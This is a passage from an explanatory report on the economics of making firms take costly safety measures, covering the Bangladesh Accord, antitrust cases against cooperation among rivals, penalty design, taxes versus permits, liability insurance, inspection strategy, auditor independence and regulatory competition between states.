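The Accord could be enforced against brands as well. Disputes went first to a committee of three union and three company representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, and then to arbitrators whose decisions a court in the brand's home country could enforce. In 2016 two global unions brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and to ensure that suppliers could afford the work. Procedural arguments followed, some of them because the Accord did not say who should appoint the presiding arbitrator (Levine and Ambast, 2020, *The Bangladesh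 Accord Arbitrations*). Both brands settled before any hearing on the merits. One agreed to pay $2.3 million (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*). The arbitrators kept the names of both brands secret (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2018, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*), which spared the brands most of the damage to their reputations.

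The brands had made their promises to unions, which was important because competitors who sign a code with each other may all prefer to let it lapse, as the chemical firms perhaps did. The unions represented the people at risk and had nothing to gain from letting the brands break their promises.

The evidence on safety is encouraging but mostly lacks controls for other causes. The Nation, citing the Solidarity Center and researchers at New York University, reported that major factory accidents fell from about 17 in 2013 to between two and five a year by 2017. The Accord cannot be credited with all of that decline. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Target, had set up a less demanding scheme called the Alliance, and the government and the international press were watching the factories after Rana Plaza.

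The best controlled study, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024), was a field experiment on the Alliance that tested whether buyers could make factories obey a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Safety improved with no detectable loss of efficiency, according to Columbia Business School. Pressure from buyers can therefore probably work, at least for a cheap measure like a committee. Rebuilding a factory's columns costs far more. In interviews reported on an LSE blog, factory managers said they had to make expensive improvements without financial help, and none had received a loan. Brands may therefore have kept their promise to pay least well of all their promises.

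Participation was also uneven. *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2021) used American customs records to identify which importers could have joined the Accord or the Alliance. Companies with well-known consumer brands, publicly listed companies and large importers were more likely to sign, and companies based in the United States were much less likely to. Importers without a public name to protect had little reason to join. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh to signatories of either scheme, though the real share may be higher because customs records leave some shipments unattributed.

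Unlike many voluntary schemes, the Accord has lasted. Brands renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023 and extended it to Pakistan, and it had 300 signatories by September 2026. In Bangladesh, a local council took over the inspections in 2020. Factory owners' associations hold six of the council's eighteen seats, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement on Health and Safety*. This gives the inspected firms a say in the inspections. The public list still shows many factories behind schedule.

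### Why the law distrusts agreements between rivals

The firms with the $2 safeguard could also solve their problem by agreement. If they all install it on the same day, the price rises by about $2 and no rival can undercut them by leaving it out. Outsiders gain $5 a unit, while buyers lose $1.50 because they pay $2 for something worth 50 cents to them. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids many such agreements, because rivals who can agree to adopt a safeguard can also agree on its price or agree not to adopt it.

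In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install them only on agreed dates. California's law gave the car makers a motive. It made such devices compulsory once the state had approved two that worked, so a company that invented a good one would have raised costs for all of them. In 1964 the makers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved four devices from outside suppliers, the makers were able to fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, through a consent decree, a court order accepted by both sides, that barred them from such agreements.

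The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A bigger tank of the fluid allows cleaner exhaust but takes up space in the car. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should run between refills, and assured each other that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, €875 million in all. Daimler escaped a fine of €727 million because it had reported the others. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimated the harm from the extra pollution this collusion caused. The companies had not agreed on prices, and the Commission accepted some of their cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the fluid.

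In April 2025 the Commission also fined 15 car makers and their European association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Among other things, they had agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, so that buyers would not start choosing cars by it, which in terms of the safeguard means they had agreed to keep v low.

### When cooperation lowers sustainability

Firms can make such agreements in good faith. In *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (2017), the economists Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel model two firms that first decide how much to invest in making their products more sustainable, and then compete on price or output. Buyers in the model will pay for sustainability. The firms invest less if they are allowed to choose their investments together.

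Part of what a firm gains from a better product is profit taken from its rival, so firms that decide jointly may reject an improvement that one of them would have made alone. Suppose an improvement would cost firm A $80,000 and bring it $100,000, of which $40,000 is profit taken from firm B. A would go ahead on its own. If the two firms decide jointly, they count only the $60,000 that doesn't come from B, which is less than the $80,000 cost, so they drop the project.

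In the model, letting firms fix prices while they still compete on sustainability has the opposite effect. Each customer is then worth more, so each firm invests more in sustainability to attract customers. Buyers can even end up better off if the products are close substitutes and the investment is cheap enough. This result is awkward for competition authorities, which have been more willing to allow cooperation on sustainability than on prices.

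The result depends on buyers paying for the improvement. They pay only 50 cents for the $2 safeguard, so competing firms that care only about profit install nothing, and an agreement could not make them install less. The case for allowing an agreement is strongest where the cost gap is large and weakest where firms would have competed to be cleaner anyway. An authority has to find out which situation applies, and the companies asking for permission know more about that than it does.

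Competition law can prevent firms from agreeing to raise standards together. In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors agreed that by 2020 supermarkets would sell only chicken raised to somewhat better welfare standards, a plan they called the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The Dutch competition authority surveyed shoppers and concluded in 2015 that they valued the improvements at €0.82 a kilo, while the improvements would raise costs by €1.46 a kilo. It told the companies that the agreement would probably break the law.

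The authority counted what shoppers would pay for better chicken welfare, but gave no weight to the chickens' own interests. After the ban, campaigners kept up their pressure and supermarkets introduced their own welfare standards. In 2020 the authority reported that the chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets met higher standards than the agreement would have required. Publicity around the agreement may have contributed to this.

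### What the law allows now

European law exempts a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits that the firms could not achieve with a lesser restriction, gives consumers a fair share of them, and leaves enough competition. Under the Commission's June 2023 guidelines on applying these rules to sustainability, consumers must be no worse off overall, but a benefit to society can count towards their share if the product's buyers and the people who enjoy the benefit are largely the same. In the $2 example buyers lose $1.50, so the agreement passes this test only if at least 30% of the $5 saved for outsiders goes to the buyers themselves. Cleaner air in a city where everybody drives might qualify, but cleaner water in Bangladesh would not count as a benefit to shoppers in Germany unless they were willing to pay for it.

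The guidelines also give some protection to joint sustainability standards that meet certain conditions. The process must be open to all competitors, nobody may be forced to join, members must be free to do more than the standard requires, and the firms may not exchange more sensitive information than they need. The standard must also either cover no more than 20% of the market or cause no significant rise in price or fall in quality. This last condition would be hard to meet for a scheme meant to stop careless rivals from undercutting careful ones, because such a scheme works best when it covers nearly everyone and raises everyone's price.

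Companies can ask the Commission for informal advice, and in July 2025 it gave qualified approval to port terminal operators that wanted to cooperate on buying electric equipment. Britain is more permissive about climate agreements. Since October 2023, its competition authority has counted their benefits to all British consumers, including those who don't buy the product.

American law leaves less room for such agreements. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. This is the problem this report describes, raised by people who knew the subject, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the argument was true. The Court held that judges may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but that a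 defendant cannot argue that "competition itself is unreasonable". It left any danger from price competition for Congress to address.

The 1978 rule still applies in December 2026 and is central to the dispute over whether AI companies may agree to slow down. The United States has no counterpart to the European guidelines on sustainability. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less advice. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission closed an inquiry into a pact in which truck makers had promised California to follow its emission rules even if courts struck them down. It did so only after the makers disavowed the pact.

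Some cooperation remains lawful. American companies can write technical safety standards together through open procedures and share research within limits, and each can decide on its own to be careful. They can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the antitrust laws do not forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government, even for a rule that would hurt their rivals.

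## How an enforced rule changes what firms choose

A law that binds every competitor can work where a promise or a code fails, because it changes the payoffs. Suppose the government fines careless firms. In the two-firm game, this reduces every payoff a firm gets by being careless by the expected penalty e (the fine times the chance of paying it).

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − e |
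| **A careless** | 5 − e, 0 | 1 − e, 1 − e |

Before the fine, a firm gained 1 by being careless if its rival was careless, and 2 if its rival was careful. The penalty must exceed the gain in each case to make being careful the better choice.

| Expected penalty | What the firms do | Example | Payoffs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both careless | e = 0.5 | 0.5 each |
| Between 1 and 2 | One careful, one careless | e = 1.5 | 0 and 3.5 |
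| Above 2 | Both careful | e = 2.5 | 3 each |

If the fine is below 1, the firms behave as they did before and pay it. If it is above 2, care is the dominant choice, so neither firm has to trust the other. Both avoid the fine and earn 3 each, instead of the 1 they earned without the law, so an industry in this position should welcome the rule.

Between 1 and 2 the game becomes chicken. With e at 1.5, a careless firm that faces a careless rival gets −0.5 and would do better to be careful and get 0. A careless firm that faces a careful rival gets 3.5, which is still more than 3. One firm therefore obeys and the other doesn't. (There is also an equilibrium in which each firm is careful with probability e − 1, which is 50% here.)

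A rule of this strength can reward the firm that ignores it. Before the rule, each firm earned 1. Now the careless firm earns 3.5 after its expected fine, while the careful firm earns 0 and would be better off with no rule or a stronger one. Outsiders gain something because one firm has stopped harming them, but at the careful firm's expense.

When both firms face the same penalty, the payoffs don't determine which one obeys, but in practice the penalty often differs between firms. If A is a famous company that would lose customers after a conviction, its penalty e might be 2.5, while that of its obscure rival B is 1.5. A is then careful whatever B does, and B, knowing this, is careless.

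Not every industry has a middle zone like this one. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 3 by being careless no matter how many others are careful, so all ten change at once when e passes 3. In the Chilean car inspection example, expected penalties between about $5 and $7 a car produced an assurance game. A government could raise the expected penalty above $7 until the stations became honest, then lower it to $6, and neither station would gain by being the only one to cheat again.

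### The penalty per unit

The safeguard costs $2 a unit but is worth 50 cents to buyers, so a firm that leaves it out gains $1.50 a unit. To deter this, the expected penalty must be at least that much. If inspectors catch one in ten firms that leave it out, the fine must be at least $15 a unit, which is more than the product's retail price.

| Chance of catching a careless firm | Smallest fine that works, per unit | For a firm selling 100,000 units |
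|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3 | $300,000 |
| 25% | $6 | $600,000 |
| 10% | $15 | $1.5 million |
| 1% | $150 | $15 million |

If buyers can't tell which products have the safeguard, a firm gains the full $2 by leaving it out, and with a 10% chance of detection, the fine must be $20 to offset that gain.

If the expected penalty is only $1 a unit, every firm that cares only about profit still leaves out the safeguard. Where competition had already pushed the price down to the $10 cost, it now rises to $11. Buyers pay a dollar more, and outsiders are no safer. The law's one good effect is to cut the extra cost of including the safeguard from $1.50 a unit to 50 cents. An owner with enough margin will now include it if she values a stranger's dollar at 10 cents or more, where before she had to value it at 30 cents.

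Once the expected penalty passes $1.50, every firm installs the safeguard and the price in a competitive market rises to $12. As with the agreement among rivals, buyers lose $1.50 a unit and outsiders gain $5. If the law covers every rival, even a firm with no margin can afford the safeguard, because its rivals bear the same cost and can't undercut it.

### Mandates, taxes and permits

A fine for leaving out the safeguard amounts to a mandate, which works well if the safeguard is worth its cost at every firm. But suppose three firms each sell 100,000 units, and the safeguard costs them $2, $4 and $7 a unit because their factories differ. Buyers still value it at 50 cents a unit and outsiders at $5, so it is worth installing only at the first two firms, where it costs less than $5.50.

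| Firm | Cost of the safeguard | Net gain to society if installed | Under a mandate | Under a $5 tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $2 | $3.50 | Installs | Installs |
| Y | $4 | $1.50 | Installs | Installs |
| Z | $7 | −$1.50 | Installs | Pays the tax |

The tax in the last column is $5 on every unit sold without the safeguard, equal to the harm that unit does. Each firm compares $5 with its own cost gap, which is $1.50 for X, $3.50 for Y and $6.50 for Z, so X and Y add the safeguard and Z pays the tax. All three choices are best for society, and the regulator only has to know the harm, not what the safeguard costs each firm. The tax also makes Z's product more expensive, so people buy less of it, whereas a plain mandate does nothing about harm that remains once a firm has complied.

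A tax needs enforcement as much as a mandate does. If officials detect one careless unit in ten, the expected tax is 50 cents, so none of the three firms installs anything.

Tradable permits reach the same result by limiting the number of careless units. The regulator issues 100,000 permits, each allowing one careless unit, and shares them equally among the firms. X will sell its permits for anything over $1.50 each and Y for anything over $3.50, while Z would pay up to $6.50, so Z ends up with all of them. But the regulator had to guess the right number. With 200,000 permits, Y would stay careless too.

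If the regulator knew every firm's costs, it could use a tax or a limit on quantity and get the same outcome. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974, worked out which to choose when it doesn't. A tax fixes what firms pay and leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. The limit is better if the benefit of one more unit of cleaning changes faster than its cost as cleaning increases. In his formula, the advantage of the tax is

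σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit, C″ is how fast that cost rises, and B″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit falls. Suppose the error is $2 either way and the cost rises by $1 with each unit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents with each unit, the tax is better by $1. If it falls by $3, the limit is better by $4.

In one of Weitzman's examples, a river becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Near that level a small mistake matters a great deal, so a limit is safer than a tax. In another, an emergency rescue needs the right number of aircraft, and announcing a price per flight would be a poor way to get it. In the safeguard example, each careless unit does $5 of harm however many there are, so B″ is zero and a tax is better. A tax also becomes more attractive when many firms have unrelated costs,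 because a single price shifts the work to the firms that can do it cheaply.

Permits do that too, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, shows that trading can be worse than fixed limits when what firms trade is not interchangeable. If two factories pollute separate rivers and one buys the other's permits, the buyer's river gets dirtier and the seller's gets cleaner, but people on the dirtier river gain nothing from the cleaner one. When the benefits are independent like this, tradable permits are never the best choice among prices, fixed limits and tradable permits.

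### When a minimum standard helps the buyers

In the examples above, buyers paid $1.50 a unit for the protection of outsiders. Buyers can also gain from a rule if they value quality and sellers offer different levels of it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) studies a market where quality costs money to develop and firms compete on both quality and price. Sellers there avoid a price war because one offers high quality and the other offers low quality.

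Suppose two competing firms sell products that score 40 and 10 for quality and cost almost nothing to make once developed. Buyers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between nothing and $1 per point of quality. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, the prices are $16 and $2, and 80% of people buy one of the products. Then the government sets a minimum quality of 20. The cheaper seller moves up to 20, and the better seller moves up a little, say to 42, to widen the gap again, but it can't widen it enough to restore the old prices. The better product now sells for about $12.50 and the cheaper one for about $3, and 85% of people buy.

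Every buyer is better off in this example, including those who already had the better product, and Ronnen found that this holds in general. Only the seller that already met the standard loses, and its revenue falls by about 17%.

The result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed that firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and found that a mild standard then makes society as a whole worse off. Ronnen's gain to buyers also does not apply to the $2 safeguard, because the safeguard adds to the cost of every unit and buyers hardly value it. However, Ronnen notes that any benefits to outsiders strengthen the case for a standard.

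### Liability and firms that cannot pay

Courts can make a firm pay for harm after it happens. If they made every careless firm pay for all the harm it caused, liability would work like the $5 tax, and no regulator would need to measure anything in advance. One obstacle is that a firm can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 that might cause $100,000 of harm. The party will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000.

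Suppose the $5 of harm per unit is an average. A firm selling 100,000 units a year without the safeguard has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $50 million of damage. The safeguard removes the risk and costs the firm $150,000 a year, after subtracting what buyers pay towards it.

| The firm's assets | Expected liability per year without the safeguard | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500,000 | Installs |
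| $20 million | $200,000 | Installs |
| $10 million | $100,000 | Leaves it out |

The dividing line is at $15 million. Fierce competition, which leaves firms smaller and poorer, puts more of them below it.

The dividing line also depends on the legal standard. Suppose the safeguard only halves the risk. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, so the safeguard saves it only half the expected bill and the dividing line rises to $30 million. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, so the safeguard removes the whole bill and the line stays at $15 million. Shavell therefore found the problem less severe under negligence. But a careful firm then pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take on too much of a dangerous business.

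He considered several remedies, all imperfect. Courts can extend liability to a parent company or to shareholders, which helps if they have money and some control over the firm. The threat of prison can deter people who have little to lose financially, but prison is expensive for society. A minimum asset requirement shuts out some firms that could pay for the average harm they do, though not for the worst accident. Direct safety regulation avoids the problem because a firm must comply before it can operate, but it depends on the regulator knowing what to require.

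### Insurers as regulators

The remaining remedy is to require firms to insure against the damage they cause. The $10 million firm would never buy full cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would go toward damage that it could avoid paying for by going bankrupt. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can check whether the firm has the safeguard, the premium is about $500,000 a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so the firm installs the safeguard for $150,000.

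If the insurer can't see whether a firm has installed the safeguard, the premium is the same either way and no firm has a reason to install it. Compulsory insurance then makes things worse, because the $20 million firm would otherwise have installed the safeguard to protect its own assets, which are no longer at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that the benefit of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe care.

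Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers make firms safer overall. Insurance weakens a firm's reason to take care (moral hazard). Insurers work against this by inspecting firms, setting conditions and charging riskier customers more. They can improve on an uninsured market only if that market already has a problem, such as firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, competition that puts firms at a disadvantage for spending on safety, or overconfident managers. Trout thinks insurers can help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders, because buyers already put some pressure on firms to make products that are safe for the buyers themselves.

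Insurers have a mixed record. American car insurers funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, which no single driver could have done. In other markets, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to meet formal requirements without making them safer. An insurer competing for customers has some of the same temptations to be lenient as a car inspector whose customers can go to a rival.

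Trout's proposal for the developers of the most advanced AI systems takes account of this. It would require them to insure against catastrophes only, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own jointly, and would bar each developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. American law made nuclear utilities insure one another in a similar way. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the paper. The hardest part may be meeting the condition in Shavell's model that the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

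### How often to inspect

All of these instruments depend on finding the careless firms. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. Because catching offenders costs money, he argued, the best policy does not aim to catch them all, and a government has to decide "how many offenses should be permitted".

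Regulators can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily, since a 1% chance of a $15 million fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a $300,000 fine. But a firm with only $10 million can't pay the larger fine, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of punishment deters more than its size, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

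The authority chooses how likely an inspection is. Suppose an inspection costs it $20,000, and catching a careless firm prevents $200,000 of the $500,000 of harm the firm would otherwise do. A firm that leaves out the safeguard gains $150,000 if it isn't inspected, and ends up $450,000 worse off after a $600,000 fine if it is. The first number in each cell is the authority's payoff, counting harm to outsiders as a loss, and the second is the firm's, both in thousands of dollars.

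| | Firm careful | Firm careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority inspects** | −20, 0 | −320, −450 |
| **Authority does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −500, 150 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the authority always inspects, the firm is careful, and the inspections waste money. If the authority stops inspecting, the firm becomes careless, and inspecting is worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The authority inspects 25% of the time, so the firm does equally well whether it is careful or careless. The firm is careless 10% of the time, so the authority does equally well whether it inspects or not.

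Doubling the fine to $1.2 million lets the authority inspect half as often, and it does, but the firm is still careless 10% of the time. That rate depends on what inspections cost and achieve, which the fine doesn't change.

The authority does better if it can commit in advance. If it announces that it will inspect 26% of the time and does so, the firm is always careful, and the expected cost falls from $50,000 to $5,200. This is hard to sustain because every inspection then finds nothing wrong, which gives a legislature looking for savings a reason to cut inspections. The American nuclear regulator's plan to inspect less because the industry has a good safety culture is open to the objection that inspections may be part of what keeps the industry careful.

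Inspectors with a small budget can also get more compliance by treating firms according to their records. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a model by Harrington that may explain why firms often comply even though inspections are rare. The model places firms in two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between groups based on what inspectors find.

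Suppose a firm saves $150,000 a year by being careless, and inspectors divide firms into a lenient group and a strict group. Each year they inspect 20% of the lenient group and move any careless firm they find to the strict group, without a fine. They inspect 50% of the strict group, fine careless firms $200,000, and return careful ones to the lenient group. The expected fine in the strict group is $100,000, which is $50,000 less than a firm saves by being careless. But a careful firm has a 50% chance of returning to the lenient group, and if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, that chance is worth more than the $50,000. Firms are therefore careful while they are in the strict group, about two years in seven. Spreading the same number of inspections evenly across all firms, with the same fine, would deter none of them.

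Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory participants responded to the incentives less sharply than the model predicts. This is consistent with people making mistakes when two options pay nearly the same. An authority that sets its penalties just above the threshold should therefore expect some firms to be careless anyway.

### Who pays the auditor

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The state could close a factory or cut off its power, and the regulator did punish violations when it had evidence of them. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so it could choose one likely to give it a good report. Factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, which is less than it costs to take the measurements properly.

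Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things about their audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work.
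- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers had the engineers repeat some of their readings too. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Auditors put 73% of the plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

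The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the plants under the new rules. The drop is therefore unlikely to have come simply from the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and nearly all of the drop was in water pollution. Part of the drop came from a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the worst ones, because the regulator mostly punished large violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits made every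 plant more likely to be caught, but a plant slightly over the limit was still unlikely to face a serious penalty.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Two years may also be too short to show whether the checkers would eventually collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

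In every audit market the researchers knew of, including the one for company accounts, the audited party hired the auditor. Borrowers have a similar arrangement with credit rating agencies. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the Gujarat regulator's help in designing the experiment among the reasons that the findings influenced policy. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, also helped to pay for the study.

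### Tightening a standard that nobody enforces

Governments that want to reduce harm often tighten a standard without changing how they enforce it. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder (2012) studied what happened when an American state did this for car emissions. Even before the change, the number of cars dropped suddenly just past the limit, which is hard to explain by chance. When the state lowered the limit, more than half of the cars that should now have been at risk of failing immediately passed. Legitimate repairs can't explain this, and Pierce and Snyder conclude that testing stations used their discretion to help customers get around the new rule.

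A stricter standard can increase harm. Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance of a $20 fine on each unit that fails the standard, so the expected penalty is $2. The required safeguard costs $2 per unit and buyers pay 50 cents towards it, leaving a cost gap of $1.50, so the firm complies. The government then requires a better safeguard that costs $3. Buyers still pay only 50 cents, so the gap rises to $2.50, and the firm does better to risk the fine. Because the fine is the same however far a unit falls short, the firm drops the old safeguard too, and outsiders lose the protection they had.

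A fine that grows with the size of the violation avoids this, because a firm that misses the new standard still gets a smaller fine by staying close to it. Gujarat's regulator punished violations roughly in this way, and its plants responded where the punishment was heaviest. If the fine is fixed, the government has to raise either the fine or the chance of detection along with the standard. In this example, if inspectors still catch one careless unit in ten, the fine has to rise from $20 to at least $25.

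## When governments compete to regulate less

A fine works only on firms that a government can reach. Under a strict rule, a factory can move somewhere with weaker rules or lose customers to a rival there, and a government that fears this may never make the rule. Economists use the term regulatory competition for governments adjusting their rules or taxes to attract or keep firms. If each government relaxes its rules because the others have, governments competing for mobile firms face the same dilemma as the firms.

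Suppose two neighbouring states each have one plant that makes 100,000 units a year. As before, leaving out the safeguard saves a plant $150,000 a year and does $500,000 of harm. Each plant brings its state $1.2 million a year in taxes and in wages above what its workers could earn elsewhere. If both states require the safeguard, each gets $1.2 million. If only one drops the requirement, both plants settle there, and that state gets $2.4 million minus $1 million of harm, or $1.4 million, while the other gets nothing. If both drop it, each keeps its plant and gets $700,000. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both states drop the requirement.

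This dilemma arises only if moving costs a plant less than the safeguard, or if a plant in the lax state can sell into the strict one and take the local plant's customers. Otherwise the strict state loses nothing by keeping its rule. The dilemma is also more likely if some of the harm falls on neighbouring states. In this example, all the harm stays in the state, so a state gains by undercutting its neighbour only if a plant is worth more than $1 million a year to it. If half the harm crossed the border, the threshold would fall to $500,000.

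| Yearly value of a plant to its state | All the harm stays in the state | Half the harm crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| Below $500,000 | Both strict | Both strict or both lax |
| $500,000 to $1 million | Both strict or both lax | Both lax |
| Above $1 million | Both lax | Both lax |

Where the table gives two outcomes, the states are in an assurance game, in which each keeps its rule if it expects the other to do the same.

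### Delaware and company law

The academic debate about such races developed around company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law governs how its managers must treat its shareholders. Changing states takes little more than paperwork and a vote. Delaware has attracted roughly half of the country's listed companies, and taxes and fees on businesses registered there provide over a quarter of the state's revenue.

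William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal agency that regulates the stock market, argued in 1974 that the states were in a "race for the bottom". He said they competed for incorporations by writing laws that favored managers over shareholders, because managers decide where to incorporate. He wanted a federal minimum standard.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for a company's shares when a lax law let its managers enrich themselves. If the law lets managers take $5 of every $100 that the shares would otherwise be worth, investors who expect this will pay only $95. The company then raises less money when it sells new shares, and a bidder can profit by buying it, moving it to a state with better law and replacing the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore choose a law that investors like. Ahdieh (2012) summarises Winter's view as a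 race to the top, in which states end up offering just what shareholders want.

Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, noted that Cary and Winter both thought competition made company law more lenient and disagreed only about whether that was bad. Swire proposed asking separately whether competition makes rules laxer and whether the result is worse. Rules can also become too strict, for example when every town refuses a waste site that the region needs.

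Winter's argument holds only if the people a law harms are also the people buying the shares. Shareholders can protect themselves by paying less, much as shoppers can when they know which product has the safeguard. Workers and neighbours don't buy shares, so a law that lets companies harm them may not lower the share price. *Corporate Charter Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) argues more broadly that voters in Delaware or any other state can't impose meaningful regulation through company law until someone ends the competition, and that ending it is politically almost impossible.

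Competition from other states pushed Delaware to loosen its corporate law in 2025. In January 2024 a Delaware judge had cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, finding that Tesla's directors were too close to him. That June, Tesla's shareholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas. Other companies with powerful owners left or considered leaving. In March 2025 Delaware made it easier for a controlling shareholder to do business with the company. Most such deals now avoid close review in court if either independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders approve them. Courts had previously required both. The law also limits the internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue. Texas and Nevada rewrote their own corporate laws that spring. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the Delaware law in February 2026.

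Company law clearly became laxer, but it is less clear whether shareholders are worse off. Tesla's shareholders had voted for the pay package twice, and people who agree with Winter could argue that the old rules let a few litigants block deals that most investors wanted. Still, the change benefits the people who have the most say over where a company incorporates, as Cary would have predicted.

### Can states compete and still choose the right standard?

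The usual argument for federal pollution standards in the United States was that the states would otherwise weaken theirs to attract factories. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) described conditions under which this would not happen.

In their model, states compete for capital that can earn the same return anywhere. Each state sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution, and more capital means higher wages. If a state requires a safeguard that costs plants $1.50 a unit after what buyers pay towards it, local workers bear that cost through lower wages, because investors won't accept a lower return than they can get in other states. The workers vote for the rule if they gain $5 a unit from cleaner air, and against it if they gain only $1. Each state tightens its limit until a little more clean air is worth exactly the wages it costs. This is also the best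 outcome for the country, because nobody outside the state bears any of the harm from its pollution.

The two states in the first example did worse because a plant was worth much more to them than it cost. In Oates and Schwab's model, competition pushes the tax on capital down until it covers only services such as policing and fire protection. One more plant then brings the state no net gain, so it has no reason to weaken a rule to win the plant.

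A tax on capital can lead a state to reject a safeguard that would benefit the country as a whole. Suppose a safeguard is worth $2 a unit to residents and costs them $1.50 in wages, but also drives away enough production to lose the state 80 cents a unit in tax. The state rejects the safeguard because it would lose $2.30 to gain $2, even though the 80 cents goes to another state and is not a loss to the country. Oates and Schwab also found distortions when residents differ, for instance when only some of them live on wages.

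The legal scholar Richard Revesz used this model to attack the case for federal standards, first in 1992 and again in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). He argued that a state competing for factories is selling the right to locate there, and that competition among sellers is usually a good thing. He accepted that states can end up with bad rules when firms or states are large enough to bargain. A firm with market power can extract a rule that is too weak, but a state with market power can impose one that is too strict, so applying federal minimum standards everywhere would be wrong in some cases.

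Revesz also argued that a federal pollution standard may only move the problem. States that can't compete on pollution will compete on something else, such as workplace safety or taxes, and stopping that would require the federal government to make every regulatory and tax decision.

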